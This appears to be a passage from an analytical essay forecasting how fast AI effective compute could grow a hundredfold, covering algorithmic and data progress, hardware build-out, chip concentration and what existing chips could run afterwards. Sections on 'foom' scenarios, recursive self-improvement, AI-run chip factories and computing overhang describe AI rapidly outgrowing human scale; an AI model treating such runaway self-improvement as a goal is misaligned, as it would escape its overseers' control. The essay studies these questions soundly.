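Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, divides advances into compute-independent ones, which already help small models, and compute-dependent ones, which help only in large training runs. His team at the University of Chicago tested several of each kind on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters and reported the results in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Three compute-independent advances together improved efficiency about 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent advances either did not help the model or made it slightly worse.

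Researchers can underrate a method, as they did with multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. When it appeared in 2019, they tried it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and saw little benefit. Several developers of larger models adopted it later, when memory had become a serious constraint.

Josephson estimates from the wider literature that compute-dependent advances bring gains of 10- to 50-fold or more and account for perhaps 99% of all the efficiency gained so far. His own experiments can't confirm those figures, because he ran them at only one small scale. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances he found were the Transformer or modifications of it, so the 99% largely reflects the importance of one invention. The 3.5-fold figure is also an imprecise measure of compute saved, because one of its three components, FlashAttention, makes training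 faster without reducing the number of operations.

Josephson concludes that developers with little compute will have trouble finding the next large advance. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can run a series of smaller experiments and extrapolate, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford experiments at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than most outsiders have. They could both be right if middle-sized experiments are enough to find compute-dependent methods, because such discoveries would then be hard for a university but not for a large company.

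Reinforcement learning may be another method that had to wait for scale. In it, a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, so it learns almost nothing if it never succeeds. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it began to work on language models partly because ordinary pre-training had made them good enough to solve some problems by themselves. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the Transformer's benefit changes with compute, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning. If its benefit also grows with scale, the jump in mathematics and coding that came with reasoning models depended on years of earlier spending as well as on a new method.

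### Better data and the $73 copy of GPT-2

The Transformer and the smaller refinements don't account for all of the gains. At Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, training would have become nearly a million times as efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain an improvement that large. Epoch AI suggests that much of it came from data, which developers now filter heavily, generate with other models and buy from specialists for billions of dollars.

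*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website, separates the gains from better data from those due to better model recipes. The researchers chose one published model recipe and one public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 to the 2025 data improved efficiency 12-fold, while moving from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe improved it 3.7-fold.

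Those figures multiply to 44, but the combined improvement was again smaller than the product, at about fifteenfold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The result may not hold for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and so benefit less from careful filtering. Newer designs also made very large training runs stable enough to complete, a benefit that doesn't appear as a saving in compute. Most of the data sets were selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can improve such a selection only so far before they need new text.

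In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes sorts progress in language models into five kinds. The first is improvements to the core learning algorithm, which he thinks have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The second made it practical for models to read long texts, and he doesn't know how to quantify it. The third is engineering that makes a given algorithm run faster on particular chips, and the fourth is better data. The fifth includes reasoning and the ability to handle images, which give models new uses and are hard to express as efficiency.

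Engineering for particular chips can produce large gains quickly, but only until the chip reaches its peak speed. A careless first version of a program might leave room for a twentyfold improvement. A reader of Byrnes's essay collected figures for large training runs from 2019 to 2025, and most used between 30% and 55% of peak speed. A laboratory at 40% could become at most 2.5 times faster this way.

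Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. By Karpathy's figures, GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, roughly a 600th as much. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

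In his example, algorithms and data together account for a 40-fold gain over seven years, or only about 1.7-fold a year. But he chose the factors to see whether a plausible set could reach 600, and says he didn't examine them closely. The example shows that his account could be right, but it doesn't measure how much each source contributed. It also concerns a small model, where methods that depend on scale help least.

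Dario Amodei of Anthropic is much more optimistic. He wrote that companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and every once in a while 10-fold, and guessed that the total was about fourfold a year. Two of the rare tenfold improvements would make a hundredfold gain if they multiplied cleanly. Byrnes suspects that some of these gains are double-counted. Suppose a company buys more chips, its use of them falls from 60% to 40% of peak because they are harder to coordinate, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Amodei might count that as a 1.5-fold software gain, but multiplying it by the growth in chips would count part of the hardware twice. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a large language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the laboratories' internal records.

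### The argument for a sudden leap

A new learning method could still be far more efficient than anything in this record. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that AI might advance this way. *Foom & Doom 1*, another essay by Byrnes, describes the typical scenario, in which a small team uses very little compute to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Self-improvement drives the last part of the rise, but the scenario also requires a learning method that uses a tiny fraction of the compute in today's training runs.

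Byrnes expects such a method eventually. He thinks that, unlike language models, it will not get its abilities from a huge collection of human writing, and that it will need little compute to reach human-level ability from scratch. Researchers could then try many versions in the time it now takes to train one large language model, so a crude first version might become efficient very quickly.

People who think one discovery could make AI a hundred times more efficient usually point to the human brain. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in its first thirty years. Forethought puts today's training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 10 to 1,000 times as much. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore cut training compute a hundredfold or more.

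But *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* uses the estimate to argue that the brain's method may not be dramatically better, because artificial networks trained with as much compute as a brain uses already have much of human intelligence. The essay predicts that human-level AI will need about as much training compute as GPT-4, and superintelligence far more. It also says that a brain moves about as much data to and from memory as it performs operations, while AI chips can calculate 100 to 1,000 times as fast as they can move data. A brain-like method might therefore run slowly on existing chips even if it needed few operations.

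### Why smaller gains might come first

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in their book-length debate, expects innovation to consist mostly of small improvements spread across many organisations. Because these organisations copy and buy from one another, one team is unlikely to get far ahead through a single insight. The past decade fits his view better than Yudkowsky's, since AI advanced through enormous growth in compute and the work of many competing groups. Yudkowsky's side can answer that this history shows how much compute today's methods need, and that a better method might need much less.

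The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument based on competition. If a much more powerful approach existed and could make its owners rich, many people would be looking for it, and somebody would probably find a weaker version first. Progress would then be fast but fairly continuous. Anson Ho similarly thinks that innovations that could greatly improve AI without more training compute are possible but probably hard to find, since otherwise somebody should have found them already.

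Byrnes concedes that technologies with great profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, a redesign that players could have used long before. Such cases show that a whole industry can overlook a simple idea, but they are weak evidence for a hundredfold leap in AI. A better bat improves a player's performance by far less than that, and far more people are now looking for better ways to train AI than were looking for better bats.

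The Transformer is the closest AI has come to such a leap. Forethought reports an extrapolated gain of about 91-fold at the level of compute developers were using when the Transformer appeared in 2017. The gain over the best alternative at the time was probably smaller, because the comparison is with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012 and so includes any progress that other designs had made since then. The 61-fold saving that OpenAI measured in translation was also relative to an older system, from three years earlier.

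Some methods bring larger efficiency gains as compute grows, so the longer they go undiscovered, the larger the gain could be when someone finds them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2023, its discovery would have brought a gain of about 352-fold at once.

But a discovery with a larger advantage is also harder to overlook. Forethought imagines a world that reached 2026 without Transformers. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, so almost any serious trial would reveal the advantage. This supports Christiano's view that someone finds the smaller gain first. A sudden hundredfold gain is more likely from a method that shows no benefit until several parts work together, or until training runs reach a size nobody has tried.

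Byrnes accepts one of Christiano's main premises but draws the opposite conclusion from it. Christiano wrote in 2018 that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could plausibly have come close to the state of the art in machine learning within three years. On this view, researchers quickly learn to use a given method almost as efficiently as the available hardware and data allow, and few large savings remain. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports this, since he finds little improvement in the core algorithm after the Transformer. He infers that researchers would also quickly approach the limits of a new and much better method, so most of its benefit would arrive within a short time. If large savings instead came from thousands of small improvements, each taking years of work, the gains from even a revolutionary method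 would arrive over a long period.

The slow accumulation of small improvements to language models therefore doesn't rule out a sudden leap. The two sides disagree mainly about whether there is a much more efficient method that nobody has found even in a weak form. The history of language models can't settle this, because it covers only what researchers achieved with one family of methods. Byrnes doesn't consider that history strong evidence either.

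## How much hardware can be added within months

If better algorithms alone don't produce a hundredfold gain, developers have to make up the difference with more hardware. Hardware growth is easier to forecast than software progress, because outsiders can count chips and data centres and know roughly how long they take to build.

### The parts of training compute

The physical compute in a training run is a product of four factors:

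C = n × s × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, s is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves) and t is the length of the run in seconds. If a company uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, the run takes about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

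Epoch AI also estimated how fast each factor has grown in the largest training runs since 2018. The number of chips rose 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had usable figures. Total training compute grew 4.2-fold a year over the same period.

Longer training runs don't suit a company in a hurry. Extending a three-month run to six months doubles its compute but delays the model by three months. Very long runs are also wasteful, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

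A chip's speed depends partly on numerical precision, the number of bits it uses to represent each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the peak speed if the chip has circuits for the shorter format. Developers have moved from 16 bits towards 8 and now 4. In November 2025, NVIDIA reported results from MLPerf Training, a contest in which companies train the same models as fast as they can. With 4-bit arithmetic and other software improvements, its Blackwell chips were three times as fast as the same number of older Hopper chips. Each Blackwell chip was 42% faster than in the previous round. A company can switch to a shorter format in months, but it can't do so many times, because a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values.

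Utilisation can also improve within months, but by no more than about 2.5-fold for a typical large run. A company can add chips within weeks by moving them from other work or renting them, but a new data centre takes a year or more and a new chip factory takes several years.

### Growth in late 2026

Since 2020, the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also uses fivefold. Developers have disclosed little about their largest runs since early 2025, so applying that rate to late 2026 is partly guesswork.

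The performance of AI supercomputers has grown more slowly than training compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines rose 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their power needs doubled and their hardware costs grew 1.9-fold each year. Training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Most of the difference comes from longer training runs, which grew 1.53-fold a year, and higher utilisation, which grew 1.1-fold (2.5 × 1.53 × 1.1 ≈ 4.2).

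In March 2025 the most powerful AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts (MW) of power. By November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's September ranking put it at about 946 MW. Power at the largest site therefore roughly tripled in 18 months, which is close to the earlier trend of doubling every year.

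OpenAI has expanded faster than that by renting many data centres. Its total capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

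Individual suppliers sometimes expand much faster. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That was a tenth of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so doubling one supplier's output falls far short of doubling the world's compute.

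The delivery of computing capacity is a more immediate limit than money. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. But Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

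Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows how slowly hardware can arrive even after a company has found the money. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to finance more than 1 GW of TPU systems for Anthropic, but will release it in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Anthropic also needs buildings with large power connections, permits and electrical equipment, so it is using five sites at once instead of waiting for one developer to build everything. Once a powered building is ready, installation is quick. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

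The leading laboratories can outgrow the rest of the industry for only a few years. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth after that would require AI investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Electricity is also an obstacle, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

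### Testing the claims for new chips

Sufficiently better chips could get around some of these limits, and chipmakers advertise large gains. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that its Vera Rubin systems produce up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300, a current Blackwell system. The test used agentic coding, in which a model works through many steps and uses software tools. IT Brief New Zealand reports that NVIDIA also claims up to 35 times lower cost per token. CoreWeave published a smaller figure, a tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt over Blackwell.

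In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) examined CoreWeave's result. The tenfold figure compares Rubin with an older Blackwell system, the GB200, running 2025 software, and applies only at about 150 tokens per second for each user. Rubin's output per megawatt was about twice what they measured for the GB300 in July 2026 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and about four times as much at 200.

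At 300 tokens per second, Rubin's advantage reached 5.4-fold, mainly because the GB300 could barely run at that speed. An operator can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, up to the system's maximum speed. As the old system nears its maximum, its total output falls towards zero, so the new system's advantage becomes very large. A very large multiple can therefore be accurate but apply only at speeds where few operators would choose to run the old system.

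Rubin also costs more per chip, so the saving in dollars is smaller. In July 2026, it was about 1.5 times cheaper per token than the GB200 at ordinary speeds and three times cheaper at high speeds. CoreWeave supplied the Rubin data from a pre-production machine, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified them independently. Their comparison doesn't refute the thirtyfold claim, because CoreWeave tested short exchanges with an older model, and Rubin's larger, faster memory should help most in long agentic sessions.

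Memory often limits how fast a system can run a model, because the chip must keep fetching the model's parameters. Rubin's memory delivers data 2.8 times as fast as the newest Blackwell chips' memory, but its 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic is only twice as fast. The memory must also be large enough to hold the model. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about six Rubin packages just to hold its parameters in an ordinary 4-bit format. A new 3-bit format would reduce that to four. Makers of AI systems therefore need a growing supply of both advanced memory and processors, and additional factories for either take years to build.

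According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, partly because of improvements in memory. Training speed has improved less from one system to the next. In NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, the GB300 trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. A tenfold or thirtyfold gain in running a model on new hardware is therefore weak evidence of how much larger the next training run could be.

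### Moving chips to one run

A company can enlarge its next training run much faster by taking chips from other work than by adding new ones. Press reports suggest that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went neither to final training runs nor to serving users, so reassigning chips could enlarge a run considerably.

The compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have supplied roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, ten times as much as Grok 4's training run used. To use all of it for one training run, OpenAI would have had to stop serving customers and running experiments for those three months. It would also have had to connect several generations of chips across many data centres, where they exchange data much more slowly than chips in one building.

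Giving up that much other work would be expensive. The price of renting chips rose about 30% during early 2026, and Epoch AI warned that compute would probably run short soon if trends continued. Taking chips from experiments would also slow the search for better algorithms. A twofold or threefold shift therefore seems much more realistic than a tenfold one, except in an emergency or a very close race.

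A company can add to its total by renting from competitors. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. But OpenAI used an estimated 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so even taking over every AI chip in the world would have multiplied its supply by only seven to ten.

### Combining hardware and software

Let h be the yearly growth in training compute, a the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and k the one-off gain from concentrating chips on a single run. Effective compute grows a hundredfold after t years if:

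h^t × a^t × k = 100

At fivefold growth a year, hardware contributes about 2.2-fold (√5) in six months. If chips aren't concentrated, software would have to contribute about 45-fold to reach a hundredfold gain. Even the sixfold annual rate estimated for frontier models gives about 2.4-fold in six months. The table shows how concentrating chips changes the software gain needed.

| One-off gain from concentrating chips | Software gain needed in 6 months | Software gain needed in 12 months |
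|---|---|---|
| None | 45× | 20× |
| 2× | 22× | 10× |
| 3× | 15× | 6.7× |
| 5× | 8.9× | 4× |
| 10× | 4.5× | 2× |

Present software trends fall short in every row of the six-month column. But over twelve months, sixfold software progress and fivefold hardware growth give a factor of 30, and a company could reach a hundred by giving its largest run about 3.3 times its previous share of chips. With five times the previous share, it would need less than eleven months. So an effective training run could become a hundred times larger within a year without research speeding up, though only for one model and only by taking many chips from everything else the company does. The company couldn't repeat the shift the following year.

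The fivefold hardware trend already includes longer runs and any past increase in the share of chips that companies gave to their largest runs. To avoid counting that growth twice, the factor k should include only concentration beyond the trend.

With no extra concentration, threefold software progress and fivefold hardware growth a year multiply to 15-fold a year, which gives a hundredfold gain in about 20 months. Sixfold software progress shortens that to about 16 months. If training runs stop getting longer, hardware growth falls to about 3.3-fold a year, and the sixfold case takes 18 or 19 months. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use 4.2-fold for compute and threefold for algorithms, and round the product down to tenfold a year, which gives a hundredfold gain in two years.

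Multiplying Scher's 60-fold annual rate for catch-up progress by the growth of the largest training runs would instead give a factor of 300 a year, and a hundredfold gain in less than ten months. But some of the catch-up savings depend on a better model already existing, so the leading developer can't use them. The calculation therefore combines some savings available only to followers with the growth of the leaders' training runs.

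Past progress at the frontier also fits poorly with a 300-fold yearly rise in effective compute. On the ability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues constructed, multiplying compute by some factor adds an estimated 0.168 times the natural logarithm of that factor. A 300-fold rise should therefore have added about 0.96 units a year, but the best models gained only 0.55. A 30-fold rise should have added 0.57. This close match does not independently support the sixfold software rate, which came from the same data. The 0.168 is also uncertain, but abilities should still have risen much faster than they did if effective compute had grown 300-fold a year.

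### AI that designs chips and builds factories

All of this assumes that people continue to improve and manufacture chips at about the present pace. Davidson and colleagues describe two feedback loops that could increase that pace. In the chip-technology loop, AI systems do the research now done by engineers at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC (which manufactures chips) and ASML (which makes machines for chip factories). Better chips then support more capable AI, which designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots also mine materials, build factories and run them, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

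Either loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Historically, doubling all the resources for hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in computing performance per dollar. Doubling research labour alone would achieve less, and improvement should get harder as chips approach physical limits. Davidson and colleagues still put the chance of acceleration at about 65%. For chip production they estimate 80%. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, and any improvement in their design makes the return more than double, though scarce raw materials could reduce that return. Both probabilities are rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

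Physical limits allow much more than a hundredfold gain. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude, two of them within the current approach to chipmaking. Chip production could grow by another five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth.

However, neither loop is likely to act quickly at first. Training a new model takes about three months, which is the main delay when AI improves software. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but NVIDIA's sales suggest it takes about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist. Building new factories takes years.

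Suppose AI systems designed a chip ten times as fast as today's, and factories could begin making it immediately. After six months of steady production, there would be half as many new chips as old ones, and total compute would be 1 + 0.5 × 10, or six times the original. To raise the total a hundredfold in six months, each new chip would have to be almost 200 times as fast as an old one. A company could use the first new chips for one large training run before replacing the rest of its old ones, but it would still have to manufacture, install and power those first chips.

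These delays could shrink if AI became much more capable first. In the fastest of three scenarios that Davidson and colleagues consider plausible, better software alone raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then speeds up chip design and factory construction. In that scenario, software would have produced the hundredfold gain before either hardware loop had much effect.

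## What existing chips could do after a hundredfold gain

Factories limit how fast new chips arrive, but better software can run on chips already in use. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagine that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove very hard to find. By the time someone finds them, a great deal of cheap computing power is available. Muehlhauser and Bostrom call this a "computing overhang". People could copy the new AI across all this hardware, and AI systems would soon outnumber humans and might think thousands or millions of times as fast. If computing power doubles every two years, a delay of about 13 years in finding the algorithms would create a hundredfold overhang.

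AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives before the hardware to run it has become cheap. The first powerful AI is then expensive and stays rare. Which case applies depends on a simple ratio:

number of copies = available computing power / computing power needed per copy

A system can't run if it needs more computing capacity than is available. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as a limit on deployment that is separate from progress in software, and counts power, cooling and networking as part of the available capacity. A hundredfold gain in efficiency makes the capacity a system needs a hundred times smaller, so a system that would have filled a hundred data centres fits into one.

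### How quickly a better program spreads

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, applies better software to the entire stock of chips and better hardware only to new chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and adds 10,000 in a quarter. If the new chips are twice as fast as the old, they raise its computing power by 20%. A program twice as efficient doubles what all the chips can do as soon as the company installs it. Installation can be quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which takes less than two minutes to send over a 100-gigabit link.

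Creating the new model would take much longer than copying it. Engineers can speed up an existing model by rewriting the programs that run it to use the chips more fully, or by storing its parameters in fewer bits, but both methods have limited room to improve. A hundredfold gain would almost certainly require a model with a different design or different training. Because of the overhang, developers would not have to wait for factories to make more chips, but they would still have to train that model before they could copy it.

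A company could use the gain to run more copies of a model, to let each copy think longer about a problem, or to train a stronger model. More copies and longer thinking both depend on inference efficiency, and neither needs further training once the more efficient model exists. A stronger model depends on training efficiency and needs a new training run. All three uses compete for the same chips, so a hundredfold gain in inference efficiency could support ten times as many copies that each think ten times as long, but not a hundredfold increase in both.

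A gain in training efficiency doesn't necessarily bring an equal gain in inference efficiency. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so developers who need only a hundredth of it might use a tenth of each. The compute for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the resulting model would need a tenth as much compute to run. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that reducing the compute needed to run an existing ability is usually somewhat easier than making frontier training more efficient. On his central guess, the effort needed for a hundredfold gain in training efficiency could instead reduce the compute for running an existing ability about 300-fold. He is very unsure of this, and the values he finds plausible give anything from a 10-fold to a 10,000-fold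 reduction.

### More copies

Greenblatt has also estimated how many human-level AIs existing chips could run. He puts the human brain at perhaps 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. NVIDIA's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵, so each chip could run about ten human equivalents if AI were as efficient as the brain. At his rental price of $2 an hour per chip, each human equivalent would cost 20 cents an hour. The roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 could run 200 million human equivalents. A further hundredfold gain would raise that to 20 billion, more than twice the number of people alive.

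However, this calculation starts from software that already matches the brain's efficiency, which nobody has built. Reaching 20 billion would therefore take software a hundred times as efficient as the brain. Greenblatt thinks AI could reach that level on tasks such as coding, but a hundredfold improvement on today's software might fall well short.

His figure for the brain is also at the low end of other estimates. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* gives a range of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over thirty years, or about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At the top of that range, one human equivalent takes ten H100s.

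Limited memory bandwidth could reduce the number further. An H100 fetches about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory, and it can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Operators of today's models handle many conversations together, so that the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it for all of them. That wouldn't work if each AI worker learned on the job by changing its own parameters, as people do by changing the connections in their brains, because the chip would have to fetch each worker's parameters separately. In the worst case, with one byte fetched for every operation, a human equivalent at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 30 chips.

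The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions. The last column covers the case where the hundredfold gain reduces memory traffic as much as it reduces arithmetic.

| Needs of one human equivalent | Copies per H100 | Copies per H100 after a further hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, chip at peak speed | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, chip at 40% of peak | 4 | 400 |
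| 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, chip at peak speed | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one byte fetched per operation | 0.03 | 3 |

The size of the memory matters as well as its speed. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, and Kimi K3's parameters alone would fill 18 H100s in a 4-bit format. Copies of a model can share its parameters, but each needs its own working memory for the text it has read and written. In a model with the design of Meta's Llama 3 70B, this takes about a third of a megabyte per token. A copy working with 100,000 tokens of documents and notes needs about 33 gigabytes, so two of them would use most of an H100's memory even without any parameters. If a new algorithm needed a hundredth of the arithmetic but just as much working memory, the same chips could run few additional copies of this kind.

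A hundred times as many workers also wouldn't do a hundred times as much useful work, because they duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results. For AI research, Greenblatt assumes that output rises with the number of workers to the power of 0.7, so a hundredfold increase gives about 25 times the output. Smaller models also run faster, which helps more than adding workers because a faster worker creates no extra coordination. He assumes that speed grows at least with the cube root of the saving in cost. A hundredfold saving would then pay for about 22 times as many workers, each 4.6 times as fast, and together they would produce

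4.6 × 22^0.7 ≈ 40

times as much. Both exponents are rough guesses.

### Longer thinking

A company could instead keep the number of copies the same and let each use a hundred times as many tokens on a problem. If the model already makes good use of long reasoning, this could improve results within days, without a new training run. A model that tends to repeat itself or lose track after a few thousand tokens would first need more training, probably by reinforcement learning.

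Time is one constraint on longer reasoning. At 100 tokens per second, an answer that needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes a little over three minutes. One that needs a hundred times as many takes five and a half hours, unless the new algorithm also makes each token faster. The model's working memory would also grow. At a third of a megabyte per token, two million tokens would fill the memory of about eight H100s, although a model could save space by summarising its earlier work. Later tokens also take more computation than earlier ones because of attention, so a hundredfold saving per token would allow a chain of reasoning somewhat less than a hundred times as long.

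Running many attempts side by side avoids the wait. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Making a hundred attempts at a problem helps a lot when a computer can recognise the right answer, as it can when a program has to pass a set of tests. Without such a check, someone still has to find the one good answer among the hundred. The attempts may also all fail for the same reason, such as a missing piece of knowledge. Longer thinking is the quickest way to turn more efficient inference into greater ability, but only for some kinds of problem.

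### Training a stronger model

If the gain is in training efficiency, developers can use it to train a stronger model. With the values that the Chinchilla study fitted, the scaling law for the error becomes

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The last two terms, which make up the reducible error, are then 0.083 and 0.163, or about 0.25 together. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the terms to 0.038 and 0.086. Their sum is then about 0.12, roughly half the original reducible error.

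The total error falls by only 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81, which means the model gives the correct next token about 13% more probability, on a geometric average. But small reductions in this error have accompanied large improvements in what language models can do.

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI re-estimated the formula in 2024 from data they recovered from the original study's graphs. They found a larger irreducible error, 1.82, and a greater benefit from extra data. With their values, the reducible error falls by slightly more than half, from about 0.16 to 0.07. The two versions differ more in how much reducible error there is than in the share of it that a hundredfold increase removes. Neither has direct support at this scale, since the original experiments went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, while the larger model in the example has 700 billion parameters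 and 14 trillion tokens. The formula also leaves out post-training.

How the developer gets the hundredfold increase affects how much computation the new model needs to run. If the company makes the model ten times as large, each token takes about ten times as much computation, so the same chips can run only a tenth as many copies. A better algorithm might give the same improvement in a model of the original size, which would need no more computation than before.

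### A rough conversion to measured ability

The gain is easier to interpret as points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because prediction error is hard to relate to useful work. The best score on the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. At the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute calculated earlier, a hundredfold gain takes about 20 months, and the best score would rise by about 25 points in that time. At 30-fold growth, it takes about 16 months, and the score would rise by about 20 points.

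This estimate combines two trends, and nobody has measured the effect directly. If it is right, a hundredfold gain would bring nearly as much progress as the field made between OpenAI's o1, which scored about 142 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026. If the gain arrived within six months, the field would make most of that progress in less than a third of the time.

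The ability scale that Ho and colleagues built in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allows a second calculation. With their value of 0.168 for the effect of compute, a hundredfold increase adds 0.77. That is about three-quarters of the distance from GPT-4, at 1.60, to GPT-5, at 2.65. They also relate ability to time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete at a given success rate:

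time horizon = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

A gain of 0.77 makes the time horizon about 17 times as long. A model that could handle tasks that take a person one hour would then handle tasks that take two working days.

These conversions are fragile, partly because the scale has no natural unit. To define the scale, Ho and colleagues assigned one benchmark a difficulty of zero and a slope of one, and measured everything else relative to it. The index rescales the results to make them easier to read. Ten points near the top of the index therefore may not represent the same practical improvement as ten points lower down.

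A single index score also doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall ability and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. A hundredfold gain that mostly helped with mathematics could raise the index without improving other skills nearly as much.

The link between compute and ability is the weakest part. If estimated from only the most recent of the Llama families behind the 0.168, a hundredfold gain would be worth only about 12 to 15 points. The sixfold software rate also depends on the 0.168, so the two calculations don't confirm each other. The yearly rise in the index also includes gains from longer reasoning and from training aimed at the benchmarks, which more efficient training alone might not reproduce.

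### Whether any chips are idle

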